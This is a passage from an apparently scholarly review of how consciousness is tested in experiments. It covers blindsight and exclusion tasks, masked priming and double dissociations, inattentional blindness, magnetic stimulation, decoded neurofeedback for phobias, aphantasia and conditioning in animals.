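Exclusion tasks also carry a risk of circularity. Some researchers treat a failure to exclude a word as the defining sign of unconscious processing, reasoning that anyone who had seen the word would have avoided it. Researchers who classify words as unconscious in this way cannot then use the same failures as evidence that exclusion requires consciousness.

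Persaud and Cowey avoided this problem by testing GY, whose blind field they could identify independently. In *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008), a striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of his visual field, and he had to name the opposite location. He could do this on his sighted side, but on his blind side he tended to name the pattern's actual location and scored significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. His error rate rose as the pattern's contrast increased.

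This result does not depend on what GY is willing to call seeing, because his answers were either right or wrong. It also rules out the idea that the signal was too weak to affect him. However, Phillips would describe his vision on that side as conscious but severely degraded. On that view, the experiment shows that a dim, strange experience is not enough for exclusion.

### One signal with two thresholds

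A single signal can produce worse scores as it gets stronger if reversing an answer takes more signal than giving one. Suppose the evidence about the pattern's location is a number with a spread of 1 and an average of d′/2 in favour of the true location. In the exclusion task, the person names the location the evidence favours when the evidence is within 2 units of zero. Stronger evidence triggers the rule, so the person names the other location.

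| d′ of the signal | Correct when naming the true location | Correct at exclusion if nothing triggers the rule | Correct at exclusion if strong evidence triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 37% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 32% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 52% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 84% |

Nothing in the last column represents consciousness, yet the scores fall to about a third before they recover. An experimenter who tested only signals with a d′ between 0 and 2 would see people score below chance and get worse as the signal got stronger. GY's scores could come from the falling part of a curve like this.

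Testing GY at higher contrasts would help to check this. If he kept getting worse even when he could locate the pattern almost perfectly, the model could explain it only with a higher threshold, which would make the explanation less plausible. A better test would match accuracy between his sighted and blind sides, as Persaud and colleagues did in 2011. In the model, signals of equal strength produce equal exclusion scores. If he could follow the exclusion rule on his sighted side but not with equally discriminable patterns on his blind side, something other than measured signal strength would be responsible for the difference.

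The same model can explain the 2006 experiment by Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe, in which moving dots distracted people only when the motion was too weak to perceive. Distraction would follow a similar curve if weak motion was enough to interfere with the task but only strong motion triggered the control system that suppresses the motion signal. Experimenters could separate the threshold for suppression from the threshold for awareness by comparing two displays on which people discriminate the motion equally well but report different levels of awareness.

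Lau also describes a possible case of unconscious inhibition. Snodgrass and Shevrin found in 2006 that some people detected very briefly presented words significantly less often than chance. Someone with no information about the words would score at chance, so these people must have had some, and they seemed to be actively suppressing the words. If so, inhibition can happen without consciousness. Lau is reluctant to rely on this result because chance performance is the usual objective test of unawareness, and people who score below it are hard to classify.

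### Priming that grows as visibility falls

Vorberg, Mattler and colleagues (2003), in *Different time courses for visual perception and action priming*, found that priming and visibility can change in opposite directions. People pressed a key to show which way a target arrow pointed. Another arrow, the prime, appeared just before the target, which masked it by metacontrast. People responded faster when the two arrows pointed the same way and slower when they didn't. This priming effect grew as the delay between the arrows increased.

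*Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) gives further details of these experiments, which Schmidt helped to run. With a 17-millisecond prime and a 140-millisecond mask, people could not tell which way the prime pointed, even after more than 3,000 trials each. In another experiment, the prime and the mask each lasted either 14 or 42 milliseconds. Depending on the combination, people identified the prime almost perfectly, did so poorly, or got markedly worse and then better again as the delay between prime and mask increased. Priming increased with the delay for every combination.

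Schmidt's pointing experiments suggest why. A red and a green prime appeared in opposite corners of the display, followed by red and green masks in the same corners. People pointed as quickly as possible to the mask of a given colour. When the primes' colours were swapped relative to the masks', the finger started towards the wrong mask and turned around partway. It moved in the wrong direction for longer when the masks came later. The first part of the movement depended only on the primes, not on the type of mask or its delay.

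The prime therefore seems to control the hand by itself until the signal from the mask arrives. A longer delay gives the prime more time to do so, whether or not the mask later keeps people from seeing it. This explains well why priming grows, and it gives awareness little role. People sometimes got worse at a forced choice about the prime as its effect on their responses grew, so that choice can be a poor measure of the signal available to the hand. Two displays matched for d′ may therefore still provide different amounts of signal for a task that relies on fast movements.

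Even this strong priming only made people faster or slower to respond to an arrow they could see. When the experimenters asked them to judge the direction of the 17-millisecond prime itself, they were guessing, so the unseen arrow could not support a deliberate choice about its own direction.

### Whether a single process could produce opposite effects

Schmidt and Vorberg argued in 2006 that opposite effects on two measures require more than one source of information. Call the direct measure D (how well people identify the prime, for example) and the indirect measure I (the size of the priming effect). Suppose both depend only on an amount of conscious information, c, and that more c can raise either measure or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The argument then takes three steps:

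1. If D is higher in the first condition than in the second, c must be higher in the first condition too.
2. I must therefore be at least as high in the first condition as in the second.
3. If I is actually lower in the first condition, c cannot be the only source of information behind both measures.

For this to work, awareness has to vary between conditions, or D could not change. But D doesn't have to register every change in conscious information. The traditional method needs a stronger assumption, that D would register even the smallest amount of awareness, because otherwise a score of zero doesn't mean awareness was zero.

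In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner objected that a single process can produce such opposite effects, called a double dissociation, if it helps with one task and hurts another. For example, the same increase in alertness could make people better at noticing a faint light and worse at falling asleep. Schmidt and Vorberg rule out such cases by assuming, safely in their view, that more conscious information about a stimulus cannot lower a measure of how well the person has processed it.

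That assumption seems reasonable for identifying and responding to arrows, but some of the arrow data also pass a stricter test that Dunn and Kirsner proposed. The test requires two measures to move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Suppose people identify 90%, 70% and 85% of primes at three increasing delays, while priming grows from 20 to 40 to 60 milliseconds. The measures move in opposite directions between the first two delays, but both rise between the last two. A single process cannot produce this if it always helps both measures, or if it always helps one and hurts the other. Vorberg and colleagues found this kind of pattern when visibility fell and then recovered while priming kept growing.

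The arrow experiments are therefore good evidence against a single process. But exclusion scores violate Schmidt and Vorberg's assumption, because in the two-threshold model more signal first lowers the exclusion score and then raises it. A single signal can therefore make someone better at locating a pattern and worse at naming the opposite location, so Schmidt and Vorberg's proof cannot show that GY's errors came from a second source.

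Schmidt also acknowledges that evidence for two sources does not show that one is unconscious, since both could be conscious. With metacontrast, for example, visibility could fall and recover because people switched from one conscious clue to another, as Jannati and Di Lollo's explanation of relative blindsight suggests. But it would be hard to explain all of the priming with conscious clues, because priming also occurred when people could not identify the primes at all.

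Schmidt also criticises the 1998 version of the number task because its two measures did not test the same distinction. In the awareness tests, people had to detect the hidden digit or tell it apart from letters, not compare it with 5. A difference between priming and awareness could therefore arise because one distinction was harder to make than the other.

In 2024 Schmidt and colleagues extended the approach by plotting the indirect measure (priming) against the direct one (awareness) across a range of conditions. The curve rises where both measures increase together and slopes downward where one increases as the other decreases, which is a double dissociation. It is vertical where priming changes but measured awareness does not. The usual experiment tests for priming only when awareness is zero, which is a single point on this graph.

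They argue that finding such a point takes luck, because a mask affects people differently. With the same display, one person may always be guessing, another may see nearly everything, and a third may get worse and then better as the delay grows. These differences are stable over time, so an experimenter could test people in advance, group them by how visibility changes with delay, and compare priming between the groups. If priming grows in the same way whether people's visibility rises or falls, visibility is unlikely to be the cause.

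Double dissociations are still hard to find, and most of the clear examples come from response priming with metacontrast. Schmidt and colleagues mention a newer technique that they think could work outside metacontrast. It changes how visibility depends on delay without affecting the response to the prime. Stockart and colleagues list the double-dissociation approach among the issues their group did not agree on.

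### Masked instructions

Arrows and coloured discs trigger simple movements. Lau and Passingham's 2007 experiment tested whether unseen shapes could also affect how people prepare for a task. People had to judge whether a word had two syllables if a visible square came before it, and whether it named something concrete or abstract if a visible diamond did. Another square or diamond appeared just before the visible shape, which masked it by metacontrast, and people could identify the masked shape no better than chance.

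On half of the trials, the hidden shape indicated the wrong task. People were then slower and less accurate. Brain scans showed less activity in areas involved in the task they had to do and more in areas involved in the other task. This suggests that the hidden shape partly prepared the brain for the wrong task, rather than only distracting people from the visible shape. The mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was also involved. In Lau and Passingham's earlier experiment, this region was more active when people reported more awareness. In *What You Set Is Not What You See*, a review of the study, Leonard and Chiu note that researchers often assume consciousness is intrinsic to this kind of control.

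When Lau and Passingham shortened the delay between the shapes, the hidden shape became visible but no longer interfered, so conscious perception of it could not explain the interference. Shortening the delay also gave the misleading shape less time to have an effect before the real instruction arrived, so the result doesn't show that awareness allowed people to ignore it. The arrow experiments show how much this difference in timing can matter.

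The experiment refutes the claim that only conscious information can affect the choice of task, but it does not test how well a hidden shape can guide that choice alone, because a visible instruction was always present. A full test would remove the instruction and compare how reliably people choose the right task from a hidden shape and from a visible shape of equal signal strength.

*The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* reports a similar influence on stopping. A masked signal not to respond made people more likely to withhold a response when a visible signal had the same meaning, and slowed them down when the visible signal meant they should respond. The meaning of the signals changed from trial to trial, so the effect was not a fixed habit. But here too, the masked signal only modified how people followed a visible one.

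In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, people had to remember an unseen target across a short delay. They could do this when the target appeared where a cue had led them to expect it, but performed at chance when it appeared elsewhere and they had to redirect their attention. This could mean that redirecting attention requires consciousness, but it could equally mean that the unattended target left too weak a signal. Chance performance, unlike below-chance performance, is no evidence that any signal survived.

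### Looking away from a cue

Several experiments have tested whether people can learn to use a misleading stimulus. Schmidt describes Merikle and Joordens's version of the colour-word task, in which most of the words did not match the colour that followed. People can exploit this by expecting red after the word "green". They did so when the words were weakly masked, and responded faster to mismatches than to matches. When the words were strongly masked, mismatches slowed them as usual. The effect reversed with awareness, but the stronger masks presumably also weakened the signal.

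Eye movements allow a similar test without words. In *Dissociating the capture of attention from saccade activation by subliminal abrupt onsets*, people moved their eyes either towards or away from a target. Visible cues had opposite effects in the two tasks, while unconscious cues had much the same effect in both. The paper warns that awareness may not explain this difference, because a second object appeared opposite the cue only in the unconscious condition.

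*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) compares humans with rhesus monkeys on a task of this kind. The study tested 145 people and four monkeys, according to Crump and Birch's *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, and the target always appeared on the other. The cue lasted either 250 milliseconds, long enough for most people to see it, or 17 or 33 milliseconds with a mask.

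Both species looked at the target faster after a long cue than after cues that gave no information about its location. They had learned to look away from the cue. After a short cue, which people reported not seeing, both species were slower than after uninformative cues, as if the short cue had drawn their attention to the wrong side.

Ben-Haim and colleagues also had 36 people guess which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward. A star always appeared at the chest without the reward. People quickly learned this when they could see the star, but scored significantly below 50% when they could not. Monkeys scored 43.5% when the star appeared only briefly, and did not improve over hundreds of trials. The researchers conclude in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2021) that monkeys have both unconscious processing and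 something that functions like human visual awareness.

A score of 43.5% is convincing evidence that the monkeys processed the star, but it does not require much signal. A monkey that went to the star on 13% of trials and guessed on the other 87% would get this score. The star may have produced enough signal to attract the monkeys occasionally, but too little for them to learn the rule.

Michel objects that a cue lasting 250 milliseconds leaves a much stronger signal than one lasting 33, and animals may be unable to learn a rule from a badly degraded signal. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, similarly argues that a stimulus has to be salient before a learned response can override a reflex. The monkeys might have learned to look away from the salient cues without being aware of them.

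To address the worry about signal strength, Ben-Haim and colleagues ran two further experiments on people. In one, they told some participants about the short cues partway through. Many of them then reported seeing the cues, and they did nearly as well as people shown long cues. Crump and Birch take this as evidence that awareness made the difference, because the cues had not changed. Michel replies that people who know what to look for become more vigilant, which can strengthen the signal from the same stimulus. That is plausible, and one could test it by measuring how well people locate the cue before and after they are told about it.

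In the other experiment, people knew the rule from the start, so they did not have to learn it from weak signals. They still scored above chance when they reported seeing the cue and below chance when they did not. This counts against Michel's learning explanation. But the signal could have been stronger on trials where people reported seeing the cue, and applying a known rule might take more signal than being drawn to a cue. The two-threshold model predicts the same result.

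Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, disputes that the experiment found a double dissociation. In the standard sense, a double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two tasks, but the researchers varied only the duration of the cue and measured only one kind of response to it. Hampton also asks why people would need consciousness just to look away from a star when they can learn grammar and complex motor skills without it. Perhaps looking away, unlike those skills, requires people to override a reflex, but the experiment does not show that consciousness lets them do so.

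Crump and Birch suggest varying the cue's duration gradually to find the point at which performance suddenly changes. They argue that if this point were the same across many different tasks, it would probably mark the boundary between unconscious and conscious perception. The test would be useful because, if only signal strength mattered, harder tasks should need stronger signals and the point would vary with difficulty. However, the point could also be the same because the tasks share a stage that passes on a signal only once it is strong enough, and further evidence would be needed to identify that stage with consciousness.

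Michel proposes a more direct test, making the short cue stronger while keeping it unconscious. If people and monkeys then did worse, as GY did when contrast increased, the difference in duration could no longer explain the opposite effects so easily. They might still do worse because the cue was strong enough to attract them but too weak to trigger the rule. To exclude that explanation, the experimenter could add a visible cue that people located no more accurately than the hidden one. If people looked away from the visible cue but were still drawn to the hidden one, a shortage of measurable signal could not explain the difference.

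## Inattention, magnetic stimulation, neurofeedback and aphantasia as sources of strong unconscious signals

Strengthening a masked cue, as Michel proposes, usually makes people see it. Researchers have therefore tried methods that do not mask the stimulus or that use no stimulus. They distract people from a stimulus, disturb the visual cortex with a magnetic pulse, reward spontaneous patterns of brain activity, or study people who say they have no mental images. Each method requires evidence that the signal is strong and that the person does not experience it, but most of the experiments provide much better evidence for one than for the other.

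### Words missed during the attentional blink

In 2006 Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues distinguished two ways in which a stimulus can fail to become conscious. A "subliminal" stimulus produces too weak a signal, even if people attend to it. A "preconscious" stimulus produces a strong enough signal, but people miss it because they are attending to something else. If this is right, researchers can use heavy masking to study only weak unconscious signals, but might be able to study strong ones by distracting people.

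The best-known evidence comes from the attentional blink. In 1996, Luck, Vogel and Shapiro tested whether the brain still processes the meaning of a word that people miss because they are occupied with an earlier target. Participants read a context word and then watched a rapid stream of characters containing a number and, later, a second word. They then judged whether the number was odd or even and whether the two words were related. They judged the relation between the words much less accurately when the second word followed the number by about a quarter of a second.

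The researchers also measured the N400, a brain wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word does not fit its context. The effect of context on this wave was as large during the blink as outside it. In *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, Dehaene contrasts this with masked words, which usually produce much less brain activity than visible ones.

Although people missed the word on only some trials, an unchanged average N400 effect is still evidence that missed words produce the effect. If people missed the word on 40% of trials and missed words produced no effect, the average would be 40% smaller during the blink. If the average does not fall, and the experiment is precise enough to detect a drop, missed words must produce about as large an effect as reported ones.

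This is good evidence of a strong signal for meaning, but weaker evidence that the signal was unconscious. Participants judged the word only after the stream had ended, so they might have experienced it briefly and then forgotten it. Sergent and colleagues reduced this problem in 2005 by having people rate the target's visibility on each trial, and Dehaene describes the N400 as largely preserved in their experiment. But those ratings also depended on memory, because people gave them after the event.

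The N400 is also only one measure of the signal. It might reach its full size with less information than people need to judge whether two words are related. If so, the signal could have weakened without changing the N400. Still, the blink does seem to preserve more of the signal than masking does. When Noorman and colleagues matched the two for accuracy, early brain activity carried more information about shapes people missed during the blink than about shapes they missed because of masking.

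### Inattentional blindness

People can also miss a stimulus they have no reason to expect. In the most famous demonstration of inattentional blindness, viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a woman in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Researchers normally ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and treat those who say no as unaware of the stimulus.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display for 200 milliseconds. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers then told them about the line and asked them to guess which side it had been on, 64% were right.

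Later experiments tested other features and used a moving display. People counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of the screen while an unexpected shape took five seconds to cross it. The last column of the table gives the accuracy an unbiased observer would have at each d′.

| Unexpected stimulus | People who denied noticing it | Feature tested | d′ | Accuracy without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
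| Brief line | 107 | Side | 0.51 | 64% |
| Brief line | 234 | Colour | 0.38 | 58% |
| Brief line | 204, all highly confident | Side | 0.34 | 59% |
| Moving shape | 2,339 | Colour | 0.12 | 52% |
| Moving shape | 2,339 | Shape | 0.23 | 55% |
| Moving shape | 2,339 | Side | 0.03 | 51% |

All but the last of these results are significantly above chance, but they are much lower than the d′ of 1.20 that Stein and colleagues found for faces and houses that people said they had not seen. Something shown in plain view for five seconds may not produce a strong signal if nobody attends to it. Nartker and colleagues point out that some of the signal may also have faded before the questions.

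Each person had only one critical trial, so the researchers had to pool everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer. The pooled score does not show how the signal varied between people. An accuracy of 64% could mean that everyone had a weak signal, or that 27% of people knew which side the line was on and the rest guessed. In the second case, some people would have had strong signals, but they would also be the most likely to have seen the line and been too cautious to say so.

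To measure how cautious people were about reporting what they noticed, Nartker and colleagues asked the same question of people shown no extra stimulus. In the final experiment, 7% of these people said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those shown the moving shape. This corresponds to a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion 0.45 standard deviations stricter than an unbiased observer's. Without this bias, 16% of the people shown no shape would have reported one. Of those shown the shape, 84% would have reported it, and the proportion classed as blind to it would have fallen from 29% to 16%.

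This means that a "no" to this question is poor evidence of unawareness, but it does not show that the other 13% experienced the shape. An unbiased criterion produces equal rates of misses and false alarms, and experience need not begin at that criterion. People also had good reason to be cautious, since unusual things rarely happen during a counting task.

Nartker and colleagues argue that when ordinary people deliberately and correctly report a feature, we should presume they were conscious of it unless we have a compelling reason not to. They think inattention degrades awareness without removing it, and one of them, Ian Phillips, defends a similar view of blindsight. They call their interpretation of inattention tentative and accept that the answers could reflect unconscious processing. The presumption seems reasonable for someone who knows the answer, but less so for someone who feels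 they are guessing and is right slightly more often than chance.

People may guess a feature correctly without having perceived it. In the fourth experiment, some people counted black squares and others counted white ones, and the unexpected shape was also black or white. They missed 29% of shapes that matched the squares they were counting and 87% of those that didn't. Someone who had noticed nothing could reason that they would have noticed a matching shape, and so guess the other colour. Sensitivity to colour was 0.82 in that experiment but 0.12 in the next one, where the shapes were orange or green and this reasoning didn't help.

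Inattention also affects some kinds of processing more than others. According to Nartker and colleagues, earlier brain recordings found normal responses to illusory figures that people had not noticed, but no difference between responses to unexpected words and to meaningless strings of letters. In the attentional blink, however, missed words seem to be processed for meaning, perhaps because people in blink experiments are looking for a word. A failure to process unexpected words would therefore be weak evidence that reading requires consciousness, because people may also need to be prepared to read.

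### Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head to disturb activity in the brain underneath. A pulse over the primary visual cortex about a tenth of a second after a stimulus appears can stop people from reporting it. By then the first signals from the eye have passed through this area, so the pulse might disrupt experience but leave useful information in later visual areas. Researchers can also use the method in healthy people, whose brains have not had decades to reorganise as GY's had.

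Boyer, Harrison and Ro reported such an effect in 2005. They showed small targets in the part of the visual field that the pulse affected, and asked people to guess a target's orientation in one experiment and its colour in another. When people said they were unaware of the target, they still guessed significantly better than chance. Boyer and colleagues concluded that information about orientation and colour can reach later visual areas by a route that bypasses the primary visual cortex, as many researchers think happens in blindsight.

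The only evidence that people were unaware was what they said, and they might have been cautious about reporting faint experiences. In 2013 Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris tested this explanation in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* by comparing yes-no and forced-choice tasks, as Azzopardi and Cowey had done with GY. Once the researchers removed the effect of caution, people were no more sensitive in the forced-choice task than in the yes-no task.

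GY's results were similar for moving targets but not for static ones. Lloyd and colleagues' finding removes the main reason for thinking that the pulse leaves a separate unconscious signal. It does not prove that people were conscious of the targets, because an unconscious signal could in principle drive both kinds of answer equally well. But testing the function of consciousness with magnetic stimulation requires more evidence than people denying that they saw a target and guessing correctly about it.

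A better experiment would compare a target followed by a magnetic pulse with a fainter target and no effective pulse, after matching the two for d′. If people still reported awareness less often with the pulse, the pulse would be reducing awareness more than its effect on the signal can explain. The experiment would need to control for the pulse's click and the twitch it can cause, perhaps by stimulating another part of the head on the comparison trials.

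### Rewarding a brain pattern

Decoded neurofeedback does without a stimulus. The researchers reward people for producing a pattern of brain activity that normally occurs when they look at, say, a spider. Lau has helped to run several of these experiments. The procedure used by Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, has five steps:

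1. People look at thousands of pictures in a brain scanner, and a computer program called a decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which kind of animal or object.
2. In later sessions the pictures are gone. The researchers ask people to "activate a pattern in their brain" for six seconds, without telling them which pattern or how to do it.
3. The decoder calculates how closely their activity resembles the pattern for the target animal.
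4. A disc appears on the screen. The closer the resemblance, the larger the disc and the more money the person earns.
5. After several days of this, the researchers ask people how they tried to enlarge the disc and which animal they think was the target.

The researchers wanted to reduce people's fear of an animal without making them face it, so they avoided training a decoder on each person's own responses to that animal. Thirty people had viewed 3,600 pictures from 40 categories. By comparing how two people's brains respond to the other 39 categories, a program can translate one person's pattern for a spider into the pattern the other would probably produce. Decoders that used data from the 29 other people recognised an animal correctly 82% of the time, compared with 72% for decoders trained on the person's own data.

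Seventeen people who were very afraid of at least two animals then took part in five days of neurofeedback. A computer chose one feared animal as the target and another as a control, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Afterwards, pictures of the target animal produced less sweating and less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats. Both reductions were medium-sized (0.55 and 0.62 standard deviations), and neither response to the control animal changed significantly.

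When asked which of the two animals had been the target, eight of the 17 participants (47%) were right, though a true success rate of up to about 72% would also be compatible with this result. Their descriptions of what they had been doing are at least as informative, and mostly had nothing to do with the target. Someone who pictured spiders for five days would probably have mentioned it, but someone could have had a fleeting image of a spider and forgotten it.

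It is harder to say how strong the signal was. The decoder was 82% accurate when people were looking at pictures of animals, but that figure does not measure how well they later produced the pattern without a picture. They produced it more than chance would predict. When people looked at the target animal, activity in many parts of the brain, including the amygdala, reflected the pattern, but during neurofeedback the related activity was mostly confined to visual areas on the underside of the brain. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues think this isolation may help explain why the procedure reduces fear without causing it.

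The isolation is a problem for testing what consciousness does, because a pattern that cannot reach the rest of the brain will fail at many tasks whether or not anyone experiences it. A supporter of global workspace theory would say that the isolation is why the pattern is unconscious. The experiment also lacked a comparison group who were conscious of an equally strong pattern while earning the same rewards. It is evidence that an unconscious pattern can influence fear responses, but it does not show whether the pattern does so at full capacity.

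### Trials with patients

*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on people with diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. The researchers built the decoders from the brain data of 22 people without phobias, so the patients never saw the feared animals while the treatment was being prepared. Patients received one, three or five sessions. The pandemic ended recruitment early, which left 18 people in the main analysis instead of the planned 30.

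The amygdala's response to the target animal, compared with its response to a harmless one, fell from 0.50 to −0.10 in the study's units. Its response to the control animal fell from 0.31 to −0.13. Only the drop for the target animal was significant on its own. The difference between the two drops was significant after Cushing and colleagues adjusted for the number of sessions and phobias (p = 0.033), but the responses to the two animals ended up almost equal. Much of the drop might have happened without neurofeedback, for example because the pictures alarmed patients less the second time. The response to the target animal may have fallen further partly because it started higher.

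The patients could not identify the target, and none reported thinking about either animal during the sessions. The researchers could not test for a change in sweating, because the nine patients with complete data had shown no measurable response to the feared animals to begin with. Patients' ratings of their own fear did not change, as the researchers had predicted, since earlier work had also found an effect on bodily responses but not on reported fear. The unchanged ratings fit the model of fear in which an unconscious circuit produces defensive responses by itself, but pictures of animals in a scanner may also not be frightening enough to reveal a change.

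Larger trials should provide better evidence. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* is another placebo-controlled trial for phobias. In mid-2026, the trial directory PlainTrial listed it as still recruiting, with a target of 60 participants and an estimated completion date of 30 September 2026.

*PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure* (Chiba, Ide and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to treat 58 women who developed post-traumatic stress disorder after violence by men. Each will receive both real and control neurofeedback, six months apart. Previous evidence in patients with the disorder came from only four people. The researchers will also check awareness more strictly, by testing whether fewer than 10% of patients report using trauma-related images to earn rewards, whether fewer than 10% guess that the rewarded pattern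 was related to their trauma, and whether patients can tell which treatment was real.

### Learning from hidden brain states

Fear responses are fairly automatic, so unconscious effects on them may not be surprising. In *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020) asked whether people can learn to base a choice on their own hidden brain activity. For each of 18 people, they first trained a decoder to distinguish leftward from rightward motion, using activity in the visual cortex for half of them and in the prefrontal cortex for the rest.

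In the main task, people watched dots moving at random, guessed the direction and rated their confidence. They then gambled on option A or option B, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Which option was better depended on whether the decoder found that the person's brain activity just before the dots appeared looked more like the pattern for leftward or rightward motion. Nobody told participants that their brain activity affected the odds.

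Participants chose the better option on 52% of trials in the first session and 54% in the second. Only the second result was significantly above chance. In a third session, the dots gradually began to move in the direction the decoder had detected. Sixteen of the 18 participants worked out the rule, and the average rose to 71%.

With these odds, an accuracy of 54% raises the share of winning gambles only from 50% to 52.3%, whereas an accuracy of 71% raises it to 62.7%. This difference does not show that consciousness helped, because visible motion also provided a much stronger signal and people had already had two sessions of practice. To separate the effect of consciousness from that of signal strength, an experimenter would need to show motion so faint that it carried no more information about the hidden state than people's brain activity did.

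People could also beat 50% without access to the hidden state. Suppose the decoder detects "left" on 60% of someone's trials. The option that is better on those trials would pay more often, so that person could be right 60% of the time by noticing this and always choosing it. The decoders did favour one direction. Cortese and colleagues reply that people with more lopsided decoders did not do better, and that in the second session a learning model that used the hidden state fitted 14 of the 18 people better than one that ignored it.

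But the advantage of that model was small. On a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, the models differed by an average of about 2 points per person in the second session, compared with 31 in the third, when people could see the motion. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence of unconscious learning from hidden brain activity, and it needs to be replicated with more people.

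The checks on awareness were better than in most such experiments. Questionnaires showed that people did not know the rule in the first two sessions, and their guesses about direction were no better than chance. The guesses matter more, because someone who did not know the rule might still have had some experience that went with each brain state. Stockart and colleagues distinguish unconscious perception from "implicit" processing, in which people consciously perceive something but do not notice its effect on them.

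People were more confident about the direction of the dots when their brain activity fell more clearly on one side of the decoder's boundary, and in the second session they also gambled better when they were more confident. Cortese and colleagues suggest that the brain's monitoring of itself helps it to find the hidden state, and that this can happen without awareness. But many researchers use confidence as a measure of awareness, and to be consistent they would have to count this as a sign that people had a little conscious access to the state.

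### Remembering without mental images

People with aphantasia say they can form only very faint mental images, or none at all. Most of them can still remember what they have just seen. Michel argues from this that holding an orientation in mind does not depend on conscious imagery. The signal here is a memory of something the person saw clearly, so it was not degraded during perception.

*Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers* (Weber, Christophel and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 people who reported weak imagery with 20 who reported strong imagery. On each trial, participants saw two striped patterns and then a cue telling them which one to remember. After seeing only a dot for ten seconds, they rotated a new pattern to match the remembered one. Meanwhile, the researchers tried to reconstruct the remembered orientation from activity in the early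 visual cortex.

Strong and weak imagers remembered the orientation about equally precisely, and the reconstructions were about equally accurate for both groups. The data were 5.3 times more probable if reconstruction accuracy did not differ than if strong imagers had the predicted advantage. The evidence for equally precise memory was weaker, with a ratio of 2.2. In both groups, people whose orientations were easier to reconstruct also remembered them more precisely (correlations of 0.81 for strong imagers and 0.66 for weak ones).

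This is better evidence of a strong signal than most inattention or neurofeedback experiments provide, because the same signal shows up in the brain and goes with accurate behaviour. But most of the weak imagers had some imagery. On the 16-item questionnaire, where 1 means no image and 5 means an extremely vivid one, the weak group averaged about 2.5 per item. Only five people scored below the usual cut-off for aphantasia. The researchers could reconstruct orientations from these five as well, but that is too few people to show that their signals were as strong as everyone else's.

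The questionnaire also measures imagery in general, so it doesn't show whether a person had an image during a particular ten-second delay. An experimenter could ask about this after each trial, and test whether the reconstruction is just as good on trials when the same person reports no image.

### Different strategies or different reports

People without imagery might do the task without any picture, conscious or unconscious, by remembering an orientation in words, such as "just past two o'clock". Weber and colleagues cite evidence that people with weak imagery more often report verbal or categorical strategies. Irrelevant images also disrupt memory in strong imagers but not in weak ones, which suggests that the two groups store the information somewhat differently.

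If so, equal performance does not show that an unconscious image serves the same function as a conscious one. The reconstructions make a purely verbal strategy less likely, because the early visual cortex of weak imagers held detailed information about orientation for the whole delay. The strategies people reported were also unrelated to how well the researchers could reconstruct the orientation. Still, the correlation with precision does not prove that people used this visual information. Someone who paid closer attention to the pattern might have both a clearer trace in the visual cortex and a more accurate verbal description.

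Task difficulty may matter too. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, people with aphantasia do as well as others on simple tests of working memory, but several studies found that they did worse when they had to remember fine differences. One person did worse only on the hardest trials, which required the most precision. Conscious imagery could help with precise memory, or people with aphantasia could have a weaker visual signal that affects their scores only on demanding tasks. Signal strength is therefore a possible confound here as well, and equal scores on an easy task cannot rule out either explanation.

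*A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people with aphantasia really do lack imagery and are not just unaware of having it. Measures that do not depend on people's descriptions also suggest that they lack imagery, rather than having the same experiences as everyone else and describing them differently. *Missing images* reports that when people with aphantasia try to imagine things, their pupils contract less than other people's, and the attempt has less effect on what they perceive next.

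These findings support what people with aphantasia say about their experience, but they also make aphantasia a less convincing source of strong unconscious signals. An unconscious image as strong as a conscious one might be expected to affect the pupils and later perception about as much. The weaker effects suggest that the sensory signal is also weaker when people with aphantasia try to imagine something. The signal that holds a recently seen pattern in memory may not be weaker, since the reconstructions were equally good in both groups. However, nobody has measured all of these effects in the same people during the same task.

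The memory signal may not be wholly unconscious, even if it is strong and no image accompanies it. A person with aphantasia saw the pattern, knows they are remembering it and can say roughly how it was tilted, but reports no visual experience of it during the delay. The experiment therefore supports Michel's claim that people can remember an orientation without conscious imagery. It does not test whether they could remember an orientation they had never consciously seen, or keep one in memory without consciously thinking about it.

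## Conditioning experiments and claims about animal consciousness

People with aphantasia can at least say what they experience while they remember a pattern. Bees and crabs cannot, so researchers look for things they can do that seem to need consciousness in people. The usual inference has three steps:

1. People can perform some function with a stimulus they are conscious of, but not with one they are unconscious of.
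2. The function therefore needs consciousness.
3. An animal that performs the function is therefore probably conscious.

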